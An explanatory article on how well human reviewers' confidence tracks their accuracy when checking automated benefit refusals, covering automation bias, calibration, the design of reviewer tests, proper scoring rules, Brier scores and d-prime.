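# Confidence and accuracy in the human review of automated decisions

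## What a reviewer's confidence is and why oversight depends on it

Human review of automated decisions is a safeguard in which a person, the reviewer, checks a computer system's decision and gives a verdict, either approving the decision or flagging it. Banks use it for loan applications, public offices for benefit claims, and hospitals for scans. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when something is wrong, and judges its effectiveness by how far it makes harm rarer or less severe. Many organisations also ask reviewers for a confidence rating, which is their own estimate of how likely their verdict is to be right. The rating takes almost no effort to collect, but it is useful only if reviewers are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

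### Three kinds of unjustified decision

Suppose a city office pays a housing benefit to applicants whose household income is below €1,800 a month and who have lived in the city for at least a year. Software refuses some applications automatically. A reviewer then checks each refusal, approves or flags it, and notes how sure she is.

In one file, the software has counted a one-off redundancy payment as monthly income. It calculates an income of €2,100 instead of €1,600, so a household that qualifies gets nothing.

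Another applicant is refused for excessive income although she earns €1,500. The refusal is still correct, because she moved to the city only four months ago, but the stated grounds do not support it. The error matters because she will dispute the income figure or give up, when she only needs to wait eight months and apply again.

The last file cites doubtful proof of address. It does not show that the software is more likely to flag such proof as doubtful when the applicant was born abroad, and place of birth is a forbidden ground for a decision.

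The reviewer can catch the redundancy payment from the file alone if the payslips are in it and she redoes the sum. She can also catch the mistaken income ground if the file records the software's reason and she checks that reason as well as the result. She can't catch the birthplace problem from one file, because it contains nothing to compare the decision with. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) give the everyday example of someone who sees a civil servant treat an immigrant coldly but may not know how the same official treats everyone else. Gaube and colleagues therefore place the monitoring of fairness between groups in longer-term oversight, which uses data from days or weeks of decisions. Even with that data, somebody has to choose a standard of fairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements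 in AI Regulation?* that fairness has several definitions which cannot all hold at once, so there may be no clear right answer to mark a reviewer against. If she writes "90% sure" on the birthplace file, she is rating her certainty about something she had no way to see.

### Ability to tell cases apart, and readiness to flag

Each verdict has one of four possible results.

| | The refusal is unjustified | The refusal is justified |
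|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | Detection | False alarm |
| Reviewer approves it | Miss | Correct approval |

When a reviewer misses an unjustified decision, a household goes without money it is owed, and a false alarm takes up staff time. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study how people hear a faint tone in noise. They apply it to errors of any sort, including inaccurate and unfair outputs. In this theory, each file gives the reviewer a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong, and she flags the file when that impression passes a threshold. Her results then depend on two separate things. Sensitivity is her ability to tell unjustified decisions from justified ones. Response bias is her readiness to flag, which depends on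 where she sets the threshold.

Suppose three reviewers each see 100 unjustified and 100 justified refusals. Anna flags 80 of the unjustified refusals and 20 of the justified ones, Ben flags 63 and 9, and Carla flags 80 and 9. Anna has a higher detection rate than Ben, but under the theory they have practically the same ability, and Ben needs more evidence before he flags a refusal. Carla is better than both. The detection rate alone is not enough to compare the reviewers' ability, because a reviewer who flagged everything would score 100%.

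Jakob and colleagues measured the two components, ability and readiness to flag, in experiments on pay raises, where the decisions supposedly came from a panel of supervisors, not a machine. In the first study, 247 people learned a rule (an average above 3.5 on three scores earns a raise) until they could predict 18 of 20 consecutive decisions. They then looked at 256 close calls, a quarter of which broke the rule, and flagged the ones they suspected of bias. Their average performance converts to flagging roughly 75% of the unjust decisions and 16% of the just ones. They flagged denied raises more readily than granted ones, whether or not the employee deserved the raise. The harm of a denial had a large effect on readiness to flag, but its effect on ability was undetectable in that study and small across the first three.

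The task counted a decision as unjust only when its outcome broke the rule, so it tested only the kind of fault that a single file can reveal. Still, the result should worry a manager who takes a high number of flagged refusals as proof of skill. When ability is the problem, Jakob and colleagues suggest training in reading the evidence; when the threshold is the problem, they suggest something more like correcting people's beliefs about how common biased decisions are.

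### Confidence in a verdict and trust in the system

Trust is the reviewer's belief that the software is reliable, while confidence is her belief that her own verdict is right. People mix them up because a reviewer may express either one as "I'm fairly sure", but they can move in opposite directions. Suppose the office learns that last month's update miscounted redundancy payments. The reviewer trusts the software less, so she starts adding up the payslips herself and becomes more confident in her verdicts. Or suppose the software passes an audit with top marks just as the office assigns her its self-employed applicants, whose accounts she reads badly. Her trust in the software then rises while her confidence in her verdicts falls.

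The two are hardest to distinguish when the reviewer approves a decision. An approval agrees with the software, so a reviewer who has checked nothing can still report high confidence, and can even be correct to do so. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are unjustified and she approves all 1,000 at 95% confidence. Then 950 of her verdicts are right, which matches her stated confidence, but she has missed all 50 unjustified refusals.

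Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, uses Mosier and colleagues' definition, which covers omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which they follow the software's incorrect advice.

Mammography gives the clearest evidence of how strongly an automated suggestion can sway a reviewer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly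 when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller but still large for very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system was a simulation, and the review warns against applying the figures directly to clinical practice.

Whether the machine's mistake is too harsh or too lenient also matters. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), education experts revised a deliberately wrong score on a piece of student work. When the score was too harsh, their revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a person. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. A benefit refusal is a harsh output, so reviewers may correct a wrong refusal less well when they know it came from a machine. Some people make the opposite error and trust algorithms too little. *Institutionalised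 distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) describes both automation bias and algorithm aversion, which is a preference for human predictions even where the algorithm is more accurate.

### Calibration, overconfidence and the hard-easy effect

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that are right at that level of confidence. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the research up to that time, explains that when a person says "80%", they should turn out to be right 80% of the time. The person is overconfident if they are right only 70% of the time, and underconfident if they are right 95% of the time. A single mistake at 80% doesn't show whether the person is well calibrated, so checking calibration requires many verdicts.

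Most people are bad at judging how likely they are to be right. Lichtenstein and colleagues found overconfidence in most of the tasks that experimenters had tried. In one early study, four listeners each rated 1,200 times how sure they were that they had heard a signal in noise, and only one was even remotely well calibrated. Weather forecasters did much better. They had attached probabilities to their forecasts daily for years, and they found out the next day whether it had rained. The reviewer in the benefits office, by contrast, may never learn whether a refusal she approved was sound.

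Lichtenstein and colleagues gave psychology graduate students 50 questions on psychology and 50 on general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both sets and were no better calibrated in their own field, so their expertise does not seem to have helped them judge the limits of their knowledge.

Confidence also changes too little with difficulty. In 16 experiments the review reports, all using two-answer questions, average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect, which Merkle (2009) calls ubiquitous. On one very hard task, guessing whether a European or an Asian child had made a drawing, participants were right 53% of the time and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

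Part of the hard-easy effect comes from the limits of the confidence scale. If the scale starts at 50%, people who get only 43% of the answers right can't report confidence that low, so they will look overconfident. Someone who gets every answer right can't be overconfident, because the scale stops at 100%. A few trick questions can also distort the results, such as the review's example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Psychologists disagree about how much of the effect remains after correction for such problems.

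Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, explain errors in confidence without assuming vanity. People have only a rough sense of how well they have done, so they reasonably pull their estimate towards what they expected beforehand. If the reviewer expects to be right on about 75% of files, she might get 55% of a batch of tangled self-employment cases right but guess 65%, and get 95% of a batch of simple sums right but guess 85%. The same adjustment makes her overconfident on the first batch and underconfident on the second. Moore and Healy also criticise researchers for using "overconfidence" to mean three different things: overestimating one's own performance, rating oneself too highly against other people, and being too certain that a belief is accurate. A confidence rating on a single case combines overestimation with excessive certainty, and does not measure how a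 reviewer ranks herself among her colleagues.

This pattern is bad for oversight because misses will tend to be concentrated in the hard files, where one would expect a reviewer's confidence to be most inflated. This is still a prediction, since the calibration evidence comes largely from student volunteers answering quiz questions, who had no automated decision to agree with.

### What a reviewer does with her confidence

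The reviewer in the benefits office cannot investigate every refusal in depth, so she decides where to spend her time by how sure she feels. When she is 95% sure a refusal is right, she approves it and opens the next file. At 60%, she may send for the missing payslips, override the software, or ask a colleague who understands self-employment income. If she is overconfident and approves a wrong refusal, that colleague never sees it and the office's records don't mark it as doubtful. If she is underconfident, she escalates too many cases. She may also rely more on the software, since people who doubt their own judgement tend to give automated advice more weight.

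Offices can build the same logic into their procedures. Gaube and colleagues describe arrangements in which one person monitors single outputs and a domain expert looks at the borderline ones. A natural way to find the borderline ones is to send every verdict below, say, 70% confidence to a second reviewer. This works only if wrong verdicts cluster below 70%. A reviewer who writes "80%" on every file and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but the rule sends none of those files to a second reviewer. Another reviewer writes "95%" on two thirds of the files and "50%" on the rest, and is right at those rates. She has the same average confidence and accuracy, but her low ratings mark the files that need a second look. Psychologists call the ability to tell one's right verdicts from one's wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity.

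A legal duty to provide human oversight does not show whether a particular reviewer provides it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found that policies requiring "meaningful" oversight all reject rubber-stamping but offer no standard for telling which reviews are meaningful. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Laux notes that no overall assessment of human overseers' reliability is available. An office that wants to act on its reviewers' confidence has to test those reviewers on cases like its own, for which it already knows the correct answers.

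## Setting up a test of reviewers

Published experiments can't replace such a test, because most of them studied different people doing different work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow an AI system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty recruited lay people or online crowd workers, and seven only simulated the AI. The benefits office will learn more from a modest test with its own reviewers and the kind of refusal they handle.

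### Establishing which decisions are unjustified

The office first needs an answer key. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested people on images of white blood cells and used three university pathologists' labels of the cells as cancerous or not as their key. The office could ask three senior caseworkers to work through each file alone. They should record their own results before seeing the software's, because the mammography experiment showed that a wrong suggestion can mislead even very experienced readers. They should also mark the outcome and the stated grounds separately. Otherwise the key will list a refusal as sound even when its stated grounds were wrong, as with the applicant whom the software refused for excessive income when the real obstacle was her recent move.

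Successful appeals are one source of unjustified refusals, but they contain only the errors that an applicant noticed and had the energy to fight. A random sample of past refusals avoids this bias, but if 5% are unjustified, caseworkers must rework about 1,000 files to find 50. Planting errors takes less work. For instance, the office can take a sound approval and enter a one-off payment as monthly income, so that the file becomes a refusal. Biro and colleagues planted errors in patient messages that an AI had drafted, and the physicians who reviewed the messages caught only about a quarter to a third of them, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). However, planted errors are limited to the kinds that the person planting them can think of. If they are all miscounted redundancy payments, the office can't learn from the test how well reviewers catch refusals made on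 mistaken grounds.

The experts will disagree on some files. Suppose they split two to one on 20 files out of 200. If the office adopts the majority view, it may mark a reviewer wrong for siding with a competent minority. If it drops the 20 files, the test becomes easier than the job. A reviewer who is right on 162 of the 180 clear files, and agrees with the majority on 10 of the other 20, scores 86% by the first method and 90% by the second. It seems best to have the experts discuss the disputed files, keep any they still disagree on, and report the results for those separately. These files are still useful because a reviewer who knows her limits should be less sure of them. Existing measures offer little help with such files because, as Raees and Papangelis note, researchers have mostly used them on tasks with a fixed right answer.

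The office should settle these choices before testing begins. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to document a test plan that covers the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives deliberately misleading information to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI, to check that her input is meaningful.

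### How common the errors should be

The share of unjustified refusals in the test can affect the result more than the choice of reviewer does. Carla, from the previous section, flags 80% of unjustified refusals and 9% of justified ones, while a colleague approves every refusal. Each reviews 1,000 refusals.

| | 5% of refusals unjustified | 50% of refusals unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague's accuracy | 95% | 50% |
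| Carla's accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| Share of Carla's approvals that are right | 99% | 82% |
| Share of Carla's flags that are right | 32% | 90% |

When errors are rare, the colleague who does nothing has a higher accuracy score than Carla. Accuracy is therefore a poor main measure for a realistic set of files, and the office should always report detections and false alarms alongside it.

The bottom two rows matter for confidence. Suppose Carla takes the half-and-half test and learns that she should be 90% confident when she flags a decision and 82% confident when she approves one. If she uses those ratings on a workload with 5% errors, she will be far too confident in her flags and not confident enough in her approvals, even though her ability hasn't changed.

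Her behaviour may change too. Laboratory studies of visual search usually put a target in about half the displays, whereas cancer screeners find one in well under 1% of cases. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became much more willing to answer "nothing there" when targets were rare, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be too high, but the direction is consistent. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, participants found 58% of targets when half the displays contained one and 40% when a tenth did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a mock baggage-screening task in which misses rose fourfold as targets fell from 50% to 1%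 of bags. In data reanalysed by Epping and colleagues, students who knew that only 10% of the cells they saw were cancerous missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones.

All of this evidence comes from tasks with pictures, and a reviewer who adds up payslips may behave differently. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every case whether they were right. Without feedback, the shift reverses in some sorting tasks, and people who rarely see what they are looking for start to count milder examples as instances of it. A benefits reviewer rarely gets feedback, so a half-and-half test will probably give a wrong estimate of how readily she flags cases at work, but nobody can say in advance how large the error will be or be sure of its direction.

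To choose a realistic share, the office needs its own error rate, which it can estimate by having the caseworkers rework a random sample. Published rates give only a rough sense of scale. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) reported a payment error rate of 10.62% for food benefits in fiscal 2025, but that is the share of money overpaid or underpaid, not the share of refusals that were wrong.

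One workable compromise is to test reviewers on two sets of files. In the first set, half the files are unjustified refusals, so ability can be measured with fewer files. Ability seems to hold fairly steady as errors become rarer, so this measure should still be informative when errors are less common. The second set has the office's usual share of errors and shows how readily reviewers flag files, and how confident they are, in conditions close to those of their normal work.

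### How many seeded cases, and what they do to the reviewer

The office can also mix test files with real ones, as airports already do in baggage screening. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the airports' Threat Image Projection system, which inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. Screeners learn at once when they have caught a fake, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain.

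The test needs enough seeded cases that a reviewer's score doesn't depend too much on chance. If a reviewer catches 80% of unjustified refusals in the long run, then about 19 times out of 20 she will catch between 6 and 10 out of 10, between 35 and 45 out of 50, and between 72 and 88 out of 100. Ten cases are too few to distinguish her from a colleague who catches 60%. The office needs even more cases to measure how often she is right at each level of confidence, because 50 unjustified refusals spread evenly over five levels leave only ten at each.

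Adding more seeded cases changes the performance they are meant to measure. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. When they mixed 50 seeded displays, all containing a T, into 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. The seeding had raised the overall share of displays with a T to 25%, and further experiments suggested that the students improved more because Ts seemed common than because of the feedback they received. Detection improved mainly for targets that looked like the seeded ones.

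Epping and colleagues saw a similar effect on a commercial platform where 290 people competed to label blood cells. A third of the images were seeded and came with feedback. Of the rest, 20% showed cancerous cells. Participants missed fewer of these when half the seeded images were cancerous than when 20% were, but they raised more false alarms. An office that seeds many errors may like the result, but the seeding will have made its reviewers more alert than usual. To measure how they work on an ordinary day, it should seed sparingly, keep the proportion of errors close to normal, vary the errors, and hold back the answers until the end.

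### Wording the confidence question

Many questionnaires ask for confidence on a scale of four, five or seven points, running from something like "not at all sure" to "completely sure". Such scales are easy to use. The four-point scale has no midpoint for unsure reviewers to choose, and the seven-point scale allows finer distinctions but leaves fewer verdicts at each point. On any of these scales, if a reviewer is right on 70% of the files she marks "3" and 83% of those she marks "4", the office can tell that her confidence rises with her accuracy, but not whether she is overconfident, because a "4" doesn't stand for any particular level of accuracy.

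To judge whether she is overconfident or underconfident, the office has to assume what a "4" means. If it means four out of five, or 80%, her accuracy of 83% makes her slightly underconfident. If the five points are spread evenly from 50% (a coin toss) to 100% (certainty), a "4" means 87.5%, and the same accuracy makes her overconfident. Comparisons between people have the same problem, since Ben's "4" may express the same level of confidence as Anna's "5".

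A confidence rating given as a probability implies how often the reviewer should be right, so comparing it with her actual accuracy can reveal overconfidence directly. With two possible verdicts, the scale commonly runs from 50% to 100%, on the reasoning that anyone who thinks her verdict is probably wrong should switch to the other one. That reasoning fails when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the office decides that a wrong refusal is so harmful that reviewers should flag any refusal with at least a 20% chance of being unjustified. A reviewer who follows this rule will flag some refusals that she thinks are probably justified, and she can't accurately report her confidence in those flags on a scale that starts at 50%.

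Asking reviewers "How likely is it that this refusal is unjustified?", with answers from 0% to 100%, avoids the problem. If a reviewer answers 30% and approves the refusal, her confidence in the approval is 70%. Epping and colleagues used this form, asking some participants how likely it was that a cell was cancerous and others for a plain yes or no. Individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in either format when the seeded images matched the 20% rate. When the researchers pooled nine people's answers, the yes-or-no groups still missed 28%, while the groups whose probabilities were averaged missed far fewer. The probabilities evidently recorded doubt that the yes-or-no answers left out.

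The wording must also make clear what the reviewer is rating. If she is asked "How confident are you in this recommendation?", she may report her trust in the software. The test should also ask about the outcome and the stated reason separately, because she may be 95% sure that an applicant doesn't qualify but only 60% sure that the reason given is correct.

### When to ask

Asking reviewers to rate their confidence once at the end, instead of after every file, saves a few seconds per file but loses information, as an experiment with fake videos illustrates. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, showed 110 people 40 videos, half of them deepfakes (videos with artificially generated or altered faces or voices). Participants judged each video real or fake, learned the right answer, and then judged the same 40 videos again in a second round. They repeated both rounds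 with another collection of 40. They rated their overall confidence, from 0% to 100%, only after both rounds of each collection.

Average confidence was 78% on the first collection and 77% on the second, against average accuracy of 66% and 64% over both rounds. People seem to have been overconfident by about 12 or 13 points. But on the second collection accuracy rose from 60% in the first round to 68% in the second, and the single confidence rating doesn't show which round participants had in mind. If they were thinking of the one they had just finished, they were only about 8 points too confident. If they had felt 77% sure from the start, they began 17 points too confident, and the feedback halved that gap without changing their confidence. Someone who reports 77% "overall confidence" also may not mean that she expects to have got 77% of the videos right.

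A single confidence rating at the end also loses all information about individual cases, which is a more serious problem for oversight. On the second collection, participants got about a fifth of their judgements wrong both times, even though they had already seen the answers. Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants were more certain about those persistent errors, which a manager would want to know. More confident participants tended to be more accurate on the first collection, though not detectably on the second. But this only compares people, and one rating for 80 judgements doesn't show which ones a person doubted. A final question is still worth adding if its answer can be checked, such as "How many of these 40 files did you get right?", but it can't replace the rating on each file.

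The office must also decide whether to ask for the reviewer's answer before or after showing the software's decision. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered alone, saw the advice, and could then revise their answer. The popular measures depend on the first answer because they count how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a right answer despite incorrect advice. Only eight of the studies also asked participants how confident they were in their decisions.

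If a reviewer rates her confidence on the same file before and after seeing the software's decision, the two ratings show how far the decision moves her. A rise in confidence can be reasonable. Suppose she is right on 70% of files when she works alone, whether or not the refusal is justified, and 95% of the software's refusals are justified. When she independently concludes that a refusal is justified, that conclusion is right about 98% of the time, so she has good reason to become more confident once she sees the software's decision. In a test where half the refusals are unjustified, the software's refusal carries no information. She is then right 70% of the time whether she sees it or not, so the same rise in confidence would be a large error.

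Asking reviewers for a rating before they see the automated decision also changes their task. If they normally open a file with the refusal already on the screen, the test would measure a different and possibly better procedure. The main test should therefore use ratings given after the decision, on files shown in the usual order. The office can ask for earlier ratings on a separate batch.

### Making honest ratings pay

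A reviewer on a flat wage has no financial reason to think hard about whether she is 70% or 90% sure, and she may suspect that low ratings make her look incompetent. A proper scoring rule awards points or money so that she does best, on average, by reporting what she really believes. Under the most common rule, she starts each file with 100 cents and loses 100 cents times the square of the gap between her rating and the truth, which counts as 100% if her verdict was right and 0% if it was wrong. At a rating of 70%, she loses 9 cents if she is right (0.3 squared) and 49 cents if she is wrong (0.7 squared). If she really has a 70% chance of being right, she loses an average of 21 cents by reporting 70% and 25 cents by reporting 90%.

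| Confidence she reports | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 cents | 75 cents | 75 cents |
| 70% | 91 cents | 51 cents | 79 cents |
| 90% | 99 cents | 19 cents | 75 cents |
| 100% | 100 cents | 0 cents | 70 cents |

She earns the most on average by reporting her true confidence, and overstating it costs her as much as understating it by the same amount. This depends on squaring the gap. If she lost one cent for every percentage point of the gap instead, an honest 70% would earn 58 cents on average and a bluffed 100% would earn 70. An office that used this simpler rule would find its reviewers overconfident because it had paid them to be.

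A proper scoring rule works only if reviewers understand it, so the office should show them a table like this one and tell them that the honest answer earns the most. Prizes for the top scorers can undo the incentive to answer honestly, because a reviewer who needs to overtake her colleagues may do better by gambling on extreme ratings.

### When it is fair to call a reviewer miscalibrated

Paying people for honest ratings doesn't help if they lack the facts to form good ones. Many experiments on AI-assisted decisions give participants too little information, according to *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024), published in 2025 as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*. The paper's test is whether a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best response from what the researchers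 told her. If not, the researchers can't blame participants' answers on bias.

They illustrate it with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants see the details of each flight and an AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed, and they know that the AI is right 80% of the time. Nobody tells them how often flights are delayed. The researchers count how often participants follow wrong predictions, and they report over-reliance on the AI, although the participants lacked the information to weigh its advice correctly.

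Hullman and colleagues then checked 46 published studies from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a right answer and some uncertainty about it, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 had given participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment. In 25 of the 39, the researchers also judged participants by a different standard from the one used to pay them, so a participant could do what earned her the most and still be judged to have done badly.

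The reviewer who put 98% on a refusal because she and the software agreed was reasoning correctly from the office's usual error rate. If the test raised that rate to 50% without her knowing, the decisions she rates at 98% will be correct only 70% of the time, and a careless researcher will report that she is badly overconfident. Her ratings didn't match her accuracy on those files, but that doesn't show that she judges evidence badly or that the same gap would appear in her usual work. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised comparison in such an experiment can still show that one way of working produces more accurate decisions than another.

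For the benefits office, this means telling reviewers before they start what counts as an unjustified refusal, how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm, how the scoring works, and roughly what share of the refusals is wrong. A batch of files with the answers attached can convey that share less artificially than a number. Reviewers usually don't know the error rate at work, so telling them makes the test fairer to them but less like their job. An office that mainly wants to predict how far it can rely on their ratings could leave the rate unstated, provided the test has the same mix of files as their daily work.

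## Calculating how well confidence tracks accuracy

Suppose a fourth reviewer, Dora, takes the office's test. She checks 200 refusals, knowing that about a fifth are unjustified. The answer key lists 40 as unjustified. To keep the arithmetic short, Dora rates her confidence as only 70% or 90%, though real reviewers use more of the scale.

| Verdict | Confidence | Files | Right | Wrong | Share right |
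|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 90% | 140 | 126 | 14 | 90% |
| Approve | 70% | 30 | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| Flag | 90% | 15 | 11 | 4 | 73% |
| Flag | 70% | 15 | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| All files | 85.5% on average | 200 | 170 | 30 | 85% |

Her 20 wrong approvals are misses and her 10 wrong flags are false alarms. A spreadsheet can calculate everything below from this table except meta-d-prime, which needs a small program.

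### The calibration curve

Dora is right on 85% of the files and her average confidence is 85.5%, so she is overconfident by half a percentage point on average. Comparing the two averages is a weak test, because overconfidence on some files can cancel out underconfidence on others. Suppose another reviewer writes 90% on half her files and is right on 70% of those, and writes 70% on the other half and is right on 90%. Her average confidence and her accuracy are both 80%, even though she is right less often on the files where she is more confident.

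A calibration curve avoids this problem by plotting the share of verdicts that were right at each confidence rating. Dora's curve has two points. At 90% confidence she is right on 137 of 155 files (88.4%), and at 70% she is right on 33 of 45 (73.3%). A perfectly calibrated reviewer would be right on 90% and 70% of these files, so Dora is slightly overconfident at the higher rating and slightly underconfident at the lower one.

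Expected calibration error summarizes the curve in one number, the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by how often the reviewer used each rating. Dora's gaps are 1.6 points on 155 files and 3.3 points on 45, for a weighted average of 2 points. If her accuracy had matched her confidence, she would have gotten 139.5 verdicts right in the first group and 31.5 in the second. She got 137 and 33, so the differences total four verdicts in 200.

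When reviewers use the whole scale, the office has to group their ratings into ranges, and the result depends somewhat on where the boundaries fall. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, had this problem when they asked 300 people how likely it was that white blood cells were cancerous. People like round numbers, which tend to fall on the boundaries. The researchers therefore calculated everything twice, putting the boundary ratings first in the lower range and then in the upper one, and averaged the results.

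Dora's 2 points also hide a difference between her approvals and her flags. When she approves, her average confidence is 86% and she is right 88% of the time. When she flags, her average confidence is 80% and she is right only 67% of the time. She is overconfident by 13 points on her flags, but she made only 30, so they barely affect the overall curve.

The office should therefore draw one curve for approvals and another for flags. Eyewitness researchers already separate their data this way. *Eyewitness identification performance is not affected by time-of-day optimality* found a correlation between confidence and accuracy among witnesses who picked someone out of a line-up, but detected none among those who picked nobody. An approval resembles picking nobody, since the reviewer is reporting that she found nothing wrong.

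### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared penalty from the payment rule in the previous section, with percentages written as fractions of 1. A right verdict at 90% costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81. At 70% the costs are 0.09 and 0.49. Dora's total is

137 × 0.01 + 18 × 0.81 + 33 × 0.09 + 12 × 0.49 = 24.8

Dividing by 200 files gives 0.124. A perfect score is 0, and someone who writes 50% on every file scores 0.25.

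The number is hard to interpret until it is split up. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe the standard split into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

0.124 = 0.1275 + 0.0005 − 0.0040

Uncertainty depends only on Dora's accuracy. It is the share of right verdicts times the share of wrong ones, 0.85 × 0.15, which is also the score she would get if she wrote 85% on every file. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each rating and the share right at that rating. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share right at each rating (88.4% and 73.3%) and her overall accuracy (85%). High resolution means her ratings separate the verdicts more likely to be right from those more likely to be wrong.

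Dora's calibration error is excellent, at close to zero, but her resolution is poor. Her resolution would be 0.1275 if all her wrong verdicts had one rating and all her right verdicts had the other, and it is only 3% of that. Her ratings are hardly more useful than a note on every file saying that she is right 85% of the time.

*Calibeating* (2022) illustrates the difference with two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones, while the other forecasts 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. Fleming and Lau give an example of the reverse, in which a person answers 60% of quiz questions correctly and is 90% confident in every right answer and 80% confident in every wrong one. She is badly overconfident, but her ratings perfectly separate her right answers from her wrong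 ones. An office would do better with her ratings than with Dora's, because once it knows the pattern it can treat "80%" as a sign that the answer is wrong.

Calibration error alone can mislead in the same way in studies of machines. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of measuring a language model's confidence. Their expected calibration errors were all about 4 points, too close to tell apart, but confidence based on the model's behaviour had more than twice the resolution of the confidence it stated.

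Before comparing its results with published ones, an office should check which question the researchers scored. Hegeman and colleagues scored the stated chance that a cell was cancerous, which corresponds to asking Dora how likely a refusal is to be unjustified. When her ratings are converted to that form (an approval at 90% becomes 10%), her Brier score stays at 0.124, but its components change to an uncertainty of 0.160, a calibration error of 0.004 and a resolution of 0.040. Resolution is ten times higher because it now also reflects how well she tells unjustified refusals from justified ones.

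On that version of the measure, participants in the blood-cell experiment began with an average calibration error of about 0.065, far worse than Dora's. Their resolution was between 0.047 and 0.059, roughly a fifth of the maximum of 0.25. Dora's resolution is a quarter of her maximum.

### Detection rate and d-prime

None of the measures so far distinguishes a miss from a false alarm. Dora is almost perfectly calibrated, but she flags only 20 of the 40 unjustified refusals, a detection rate of 50%. The other 20 households go without their money, and she was 90% sure of her judgement in 14 of those cases.

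These facts are compatible because most of the refusals are sound. Approvals make up 150 of her 170 correct verdicts, so they largely determine both her accuracy and her calibration. An office that looked only at her calibration curve would conclude that she was an excellent reviewer.

D-prime, written d′, is the usual measure of what signal detection theory calls sensitivity, the ability to tell unjustified decisions from justified ones:

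d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. In most spreadsheets it is called NORM.S.INV. Dora raises 10 false alarms on 160 justified refusals, or 6.25%, so her d′ is 0 − (−1.53), or 1.53. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. The formula gives no finite answer if a reviewer catches every unjustified refusal or raises no false alarms. A common remedy is to add half a file to the count for each of the four possible results.

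By the same formula, Anna scores 1.68, Ben 1.67 and Carla 2.18. Dora is only a little less able than Anna, who catches 80% of unjustified refusals. Their detection rates differ mainly because Dora has a higher threshold for flagging. The theory predicts that if she lowered her threshold until her detection rate equalled her rate of correct approvals, she would catch about 31 of the 40 unjustified refusals and raise about 35 false alarms.

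Her accuracy would then fall from 85% to 78%. So an office that ranks its reviewers by accuracy gives Dora a reason to keep missing unjustified refusals. Whether catching 11 more of them is worth 25 more false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which we can't work out from any measure of confidence.

### The type 2 curve

Dora's resolution was low, but resolution is hard to compare between reviewers because its maximum depends on their accuracy. Psychologists more often measure metacognitive sensitivity with the type 2 curve. "Type 1" means judging the file, and "type 2" means judging one's own verdict.

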